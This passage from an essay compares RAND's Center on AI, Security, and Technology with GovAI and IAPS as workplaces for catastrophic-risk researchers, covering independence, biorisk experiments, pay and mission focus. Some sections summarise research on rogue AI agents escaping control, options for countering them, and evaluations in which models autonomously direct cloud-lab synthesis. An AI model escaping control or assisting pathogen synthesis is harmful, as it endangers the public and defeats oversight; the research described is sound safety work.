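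Its main subject was a letter that six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, sent to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on December 14, 2023. NIST was setting up the US AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside research. According to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023), they wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism. They asked NIST to award money openly and to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other scientists.

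The letter did not name the organizations that NIST planned to fund. Two unnamed sources told the press that RAND was one of them. The committee's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny this, and NIST said it had made no decision. In the footnotes, the lawmakers did cite a RAND report on AI and biological risk as an example of work without academic peer review.

The complaint about quality was fair for much of the field in 2023, when researchers often supported claims about dangerous capabilities with examples instead of controlled comparisons. It is separate from the complaint about donors, because a researcher under no outside pressure can still run a weak study.

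### The experiment on biological attacks

Six weeks after the letter, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which used a controlled comparison to test whether language models helped people plan such attacks. In their preliminary report of October 2023, probably the one in the letter's footnotes, the researchers had written that models offered guidance that could assist in planning.

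In the main comparison, twelve teams of three people played the attackers in four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team could use only the internet, while two others could use the internet and one of two language models. Each person had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts scored the written plans on a nine-point scale for whether they would work, biologically and operationally. Scores did not differ significantly between teams with and without a model, and both groups' plans were generally not viable. The models' troubling answers mostly repeated information already online.

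A null result from so few teams cannot rule out a useful effect. If we treat each team as one observation, comparing four teams with eight would reliably detect only a very large difference, of nearly two standard deviations. The experiment also tested models from 2023, and only on planning, not laboratory work. The researchers said that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

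Later evaluations gave mixed results:

- **OpenAI, January 2024.** In a test with 100 participants, GPT-4 slightly improved the accuracy of answers to biological questions, but the gain was not statistically significant.
- **Anthropic, May 2025.** The company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons.
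- **RAND, 2025.** Brent and McKelvey, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that existing models already raised the risk and that earlier assessments had overestimated how much hands-on expertise an attacker needs.
- **Hong and colleagues, 2026.** In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they gave 153 novices real laboratory tasks. About 5 percent of those with language models completed the core tasks, against about 7 percent of those with only the internet, which was not a significant difference.

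The 2024 experiment is still good evidence about independence. RAND published the null result even though Alstott had warned the Senate of such attacks four months earlier and a donor worried about them had given RAND millions of dollars. That counts against the strong form of the charge, that donors or managers suppress findings they dislike.

It counts for much less against the weaker claim that donors influence research mainly by choosing whom to fund. A donor who believes that AI could cause a pandemic will pay for studies of AI and pandemics, and researchers who share that belief will apply to do them. Each study may be honest while other dangers get less attention. This applies at least as much to GovAI and IAPS, where researchers have fewer colleagues working on other subjects who might object.

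### Review, publication and advocacy

RAND sends its reports to reviewers from outside the project team before it publishes them. This is stricter than requiring only a director's approval, but unlike review at an academic journal, it is managed by the researcher's own employer. A reviewer can delay a report or make its authors weaken a claim. That limits a researcher's freedom, but it also protects an unpopular finding, because RAND has checked it and has a reason to defend it.

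Government work may also go through a security review. Many reports from RAND's defense research carry a note that the sponsor and a Pentagon office conducted one after the research was complete. The review is meant to keep secrets out of print, but it can also delay a report until after the decision it concerns has been made, and some classified work is never published. CAST's donor-funded research mostly avoids this. RAND's policy is that clients and donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, and RAND (2026) states that its publications "do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its research clients and sponsors".

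Campaigning is more restricted. RAND is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which bans support for political candidates and limits lobbying. RAND also presents itself as nonpartisan. A RAND researcher can recommend a licensing system to Congress, as Alstott did in his own name, but could not expect RAND to campaign publicly for a licensing bill.

US charities in the effective altruism movement face the same tax rules, so their researchers are not completely free to campaign either. But some groups close to the movement have separate advocacy arms. In 2024, for instance, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI. Someone who mainly wants to get a particular law passed would do better at an organization like that than at RAND or GovAI.

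### Matheny and Anthropic's trust

In 2023, Matheny was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can elect some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed it to elect a majority eventually. Its trustees hold no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to prevent possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Cruz's September 2024 letter to him, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, still described him as a member about nine months after he had left.

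RAND's president had a real conflict of interest when he was an Anthropic trustee. In autumn 2023, RAND was advising the White House on Executive Order 14110 while he had a say in who ran Anthropic, one of the companies the order would cover. He had no shares in Anthropic, and the order added to its duties, but a critic could reasonably have asked whether the rules suited Anthropic better than its smaller competitors. Moving to an EA organization would not have avoided the problem, since another of Anthropic's first trustees, Zach Robinson, became the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

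## Mission focus and the terms of the work

Mission focus is the share of an organization's work that goes to the problem the researcher came to work on. For someone who came to work on catastrophic AI risk, RAND as a whole has low mission focus. CAST has about 4 percent of the staff, and RAND's recruiting brochure lists subjects ranging from children and families to transportation. But few people at RAND divide their time in proportion to its budget, so the center and the individual post are a better guide to what a job there would be like.

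RAND divides CAST's work into eight areas. Four bear fairly directly on catastrophic AI risk: the security of AI systems, the misuse of AI in biology, computing power, and technology policy. Two more, mirror life and resilience to outbreaks, concern catastrophes that could happen without AI. The seventh is the energy that AI needs. In the eighth, CAST is developing "AI analysts" to do its own research "at machine speed and scale", so a new researcher may end up supervising software that does part of the job. Perhaps half of CAST's work would be relevant to someone worried only about losing control of AI, and most of it to someone worried about engineered pandemics.

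A single post can focus more on catastrophic AI risk than the center as a whole does. In a mid-2026 residency notice, RAND requires familiarity with catastrophic AI risks and mentions teams that work on verifying international AI agreements. A resident on such a team could spend nearly all of the week on the problem. However, residents cannot freely choose their subject. In a notice from late 2025, RAND promised only "some ability" to match projects to a person's interests.

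Client work and administration also take time. According to RAND's *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, an earlier listing for what is now the CAST fellowship, fellows could spend up to one day a week on projects for clients. If those projects have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, a fellow may have as little as 80 percent of their time left for it. RAND also has more departments to deal with than a smaller organization does. RAND's *AI Bio Research Project Manager for CAST* explains that CAST hires project managers to deal with the security, finance and procurement departments on behalf of its staff.

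### What the organizations study

GovAI works only on AI, but its work extends beyond catastrophic risk. Its people have expertise in areas including the economics of AI, US-China relations, regulation and forecasting. Fellows choose their own topics, so how much they focus on catastrophic risk is largely up to them. One recent fellow, Calvin Duff, studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. That research may eventually help with international agreements, but it is no more directly related to preventing a catastrophe than much of CAST's work.

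IAPS is more like CAST. *AI policy and strategy research*, the current guide from the careers service 80,000 Hours, describes IAPS's subjects as national security, the governance of computing power and international strategy. In mid-2025 IAPS was hiring for teams on all three, according to Wildeford's *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*. The security team would work on autonomous AI systems in cyber warfare and advise the government on preparedness.

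GER, the division that contains CAST, covers a wider range of topics. In autumn 2026, RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* featured a strategy paper on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), a wargame about AI in a future US-China conflict, and a study of how well each country spreads new technology. The last two are ordinary national-security research.

GER's other AI center helps decision-makers prepare for the effects of AGI on national security and geopolitics, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. RAND's work in this field includes a series of role-playing exercises called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) reports on 26 of these games, which people from government, business and civil society played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers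 very quickly. RAND funded the report itself. Many people who work on catastrophic risk would regard unemployment as a secondary concern, and would probably prefer the exercise covered in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a "robot insurgency". In that exercise, players acted as senior national security officials and had to advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Among other things, they needed a way to establish who or what was behind the attack.

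Some of RAND's work is about loss of control in the most literal sense. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what a government could do if a hostile AI had already spread around the world. He considered three options:

- setting off an electromagnetic pulse at high altitude, which could disable electronics over a large area
- shutting down the global internet
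- deploying specialized AI tools against the rogue system

He chose options that a country could in principle carry out alone and quickly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers less dramatic preparations for such an emergency, including better safety cultures at AI developers.

In May 2025, a RAND researcher described an even more extreme project in Scientific American. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all skeptical of AI doom, tried to work out how AI could kill every human. They excluded the collapse of society as too mild and asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Few questions are closer to the effective altruism movement's concerns, and RAND let its staff pursue it.

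### National security and the option of a halt

A researcher might still worry that RAND treats AI mainly as a contest between countries and so neglects international restraint or a halt to development. Some of its recent publications fit that description. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to counter rivals' military uses of AI. It states that this is not a strategy for winning the race to advanced AI or for restricting the pace of progress. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for managing the risks of AI, but largely because a country with fewer accidents and less misuse will keep more of the benefits and so gain an advantage.

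The superintelligence paper of September 2026 is a better test, because the strategies in it range from racing ahead to stopping. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarizes the seven:

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress everyone else's |
| Co-development | Lead a consortium, including China, with pooled computing power and shared governance |
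| Preparedness | Rely on informal coordination, independent evaluation and the ability to recover from accidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent foreign programs, destroying them if necessary |
| Continuity of society | Build scattered, self-sustaining settlements in case all else fails |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and competition to make AI safe along the way |

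RAND's researchers do not pick one of the seven, because the choice depends on five things they consider uncertain: how close the danger is, whether people and AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to restrain themselves, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether technology controls can stop a program. For example, the case for a moratorium is strong if the danger is close, coexistence is impossible, and countries can cooperate. If countries cannot cooperate but controls work, deterrence becomes possible instead. Since nobody knows the answers yet, the researchers recommend spending money now to keep options open, including on technology for verifying agreements. Clark thinks current US policy mostly resembles acceleration.

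RAND studies a halt as one option among several. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A researcher who already thinks a long delay is right could argue for it more openly at the AI Futures Project than at RAND.

Other RAND authors also take restraint seriously. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games and finds that existential risks could create conditions for countries to cooperate. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will keep meaningful control over their future only if rival powers also have a stable security architecture.

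In RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr favors mutual restraint over mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a doctrine in which each country deters the other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

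RAND therefore does consider restraint, contrary to the charge, but a milder version of the criticism is fair. The superintelligence paper's stated purpose is to secure both "U.S. geopolitical advantage" and humanity's survival. A halt that made the United States lose its lead would not meet the first goal, even if it met the second.

Moving to an EA organization might not get a researcher away from this framing. At least five of the ten senior fellows at IAPS in 2026 have worked for armed forces or for defense or homeland security departments. Both sides also work on verification, which any halt would need. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin School report with two contributors from IAPS, covers how countries could check that others were keeping to an AI agreement. CAST's verification team does similar work.

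### Canary

In his July 2026 interview with RAND, CAST director Sella Nevo said models "couldn't really do much" when the work on evaluations began three years earlier. He said Canary, the center's testing project with METR, had found that by 2026 they could design and synthesize various potentially concerning products without human help by working with cloud labs, where customers order experiments remotely. The models were also getting closer to synthesizing pathogens on their own, he said.

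This danger differs from the one RAND tested in its 2024 experiment, in which people planned an attack with a chatbot's help. If a model can order and direct the laboratory work itself, an attacker's lack of skill matters less. Nevo did not give success rates in the interview, so it is hard to tell what "closer" means.

He thought the progress in methods might matter more than any single result. Canary found that evaluations using agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. It has also helped governments and companies learn how to evaluate open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

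Canary suggests that the choice of employer may matter less than the project. A biosecurity specialist at CAST and an evaluator at METR can work on the same tests, and both can score close to 100 percent on mission focus.

### Pay, length and eligibility

CAST offers fellowships, residencies and more senior research posts, each with different rules. GovAI's fellowships are shorter, but it has also offered longer positions for researchers.

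| Post | Length | Pay | Eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST fellow | Usually six months, renewable up to three years | $40,000 to $200,000 in the US | Must be able to get a US or UK clearance |
| CAST resident, 2026 | Three years, renewable | $110,900 to $183,300 | Ability to get a US clearance preferred |
| CAST research lead | Fixed term | $146,200 to $261,400 | Must be able to get a US clearance |
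| GovAI winter fellow, 2027 | Three months | $21,000 | Must have the right to work in the US |
| GovAI research scholar, 2025 | One year | £75,000 to £95,000 | Open to all nationalities |

The fellowship terms come from a summary of RAND's program that an AI wrote for the movement's Opportunities Board, so they are worth checking. The stipend is presumably a yearly rate. GovAI's $21,000 would be $84,000 over a full year, well below the bottom of the range for a CAST resident.

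RAND's security clearance requirements depend on the role. The research lead, who RAND says handles CAST's relations with the White House and the intelligence community, must be able to get a clearance. RAND prefers this for residents but doesn't require it. A US clearance normally requires US citizenship, but the fellowship is also open to British citizens and to people who have lived in Britain for at least a year.

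RAND says in its applicant FAQ that it won't sponsor visas for term employees, and a residency is a term appointment. A Canadian with no right to work in the United States therefore couldn't realistically take a residency there, even though RAND doesn't require a security clearance. CAST's jobs in Europe are an alternative.

IAPS was much more flexible in 2025. Wildeford advertised research jobs paying $81,000 to $220,000 a year. People in most countries could do them remotely, and IAPS could help with visas and relocation. That year's IAPS fellowship ran from September 1 to November 21, with two intensive weeks in Washington. The 2026 class has 28 fellows, including a second-year undergraduate and a Marine Corps pilot. A researcher who is neither American nor British may have to choose based on these rules rather than on mission focus.

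### Careers and career advice

80,000 Hours lists the think tanks RAND and CSET and the research nonprofits IAPS and GovAI as places whose work is especially likely to improve AI governance. It does not rank them. It is not a neutral adviser, because Coefficient Giving, which it names as its main funder, has also supported all four.

Several experts told 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research may turn out to be useless, according to its guide. Results take a long time, and even when a policy passes, it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made a difference or whether the policy was good. If the experts are right, the choice of research question probably matters more than whether RAND or GovAI publishes the answer.

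80,000 Hours regards earlier research experience as the most important qualification. It advises people who are unsure whether research suits them to write something, share it and ask for feedback. If after a month or so the response is poor and they are not making progress, they should stop working alone and look for a fellowship or graduate program. A six-month CAST fellowship or a three-month one at GovAI would be suitable.

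People in the field often move between institutions. Michael Aird went from IAPS to RAND and now makes grants at Longview. He still advises IAPS and is on the board of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, so his time at RAND did not cut him off from the movement. A grantmaker who has helped run CAST can judge its proposals better than most outsiders, but he may also be kinder to former colleagues.

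Calvin Duff spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, including a posting in Hong Kong and two years of language training. He then took GovAI's winter fellowship and became a senior fellow at IAPS in 2026, bringing some of the government experience that others might go to RAND to get. Nevo came from technology. He led a team at Google that used machine learning to forecast floods, and he is also an expert in information security.

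### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how mission focus trades off against policy access. It multiplies the share of time a researcher spends on the priority question by the chance that a finding reaches someone who can act on it. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a researcher at RAND would spend 60% of their time on the question and have a 30% chance of reaching such a person. At an EA organization, the figures would be 90% and 15%.

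- RAND: 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18
- EA organization: 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135

RAND scores higher because its access is twice as good, while the EA organization's focus is only 1.5 times as good (0.9 ÷ 0.6). The EA organization would score higher if RAND's access were less than 1.5 times as good. For example, if RAND's chance were 0.20 instead of 0.30, its score would be 0.12, which is lower than the EA organization's.

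The result also depends on the position. A CAST fellow who gives one day a week to unrelated client work has a focus of 0.8, and RAND then needs only 1.125 times the EA organization's access to break even. Access can also vary by subject, since officials who welcome RAND's advice on protecting data centers may not want its advice on a global moratorium.

The calculation leaves out fit, meaning how well the person would do the work. Someone who works best when choosing their own questions may produce twice as much at GovAI as on a RAND team, and that alone would reverse the ranking.

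The score also doesn't account for who would otherwise get the job. Suppose RAND's next-best candidate would achieve 80 percent as much as the researcher, and the EA organization's only 60 percent. The researcher would then add 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036 at RAND and 0.4 × 0.135 = 0.054 at the EA organization, so the EA job would be the better choice despite its lower score. Applicants rarely know how strong the next candidate is, but they can ask the people hiring how hard the post has been to fill.

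Finally, the sum covers only the current job. Someone who spends three years at CAST and then moves to GovAI will keep some contacts, and perhaps a security clearance that a later government job would need.
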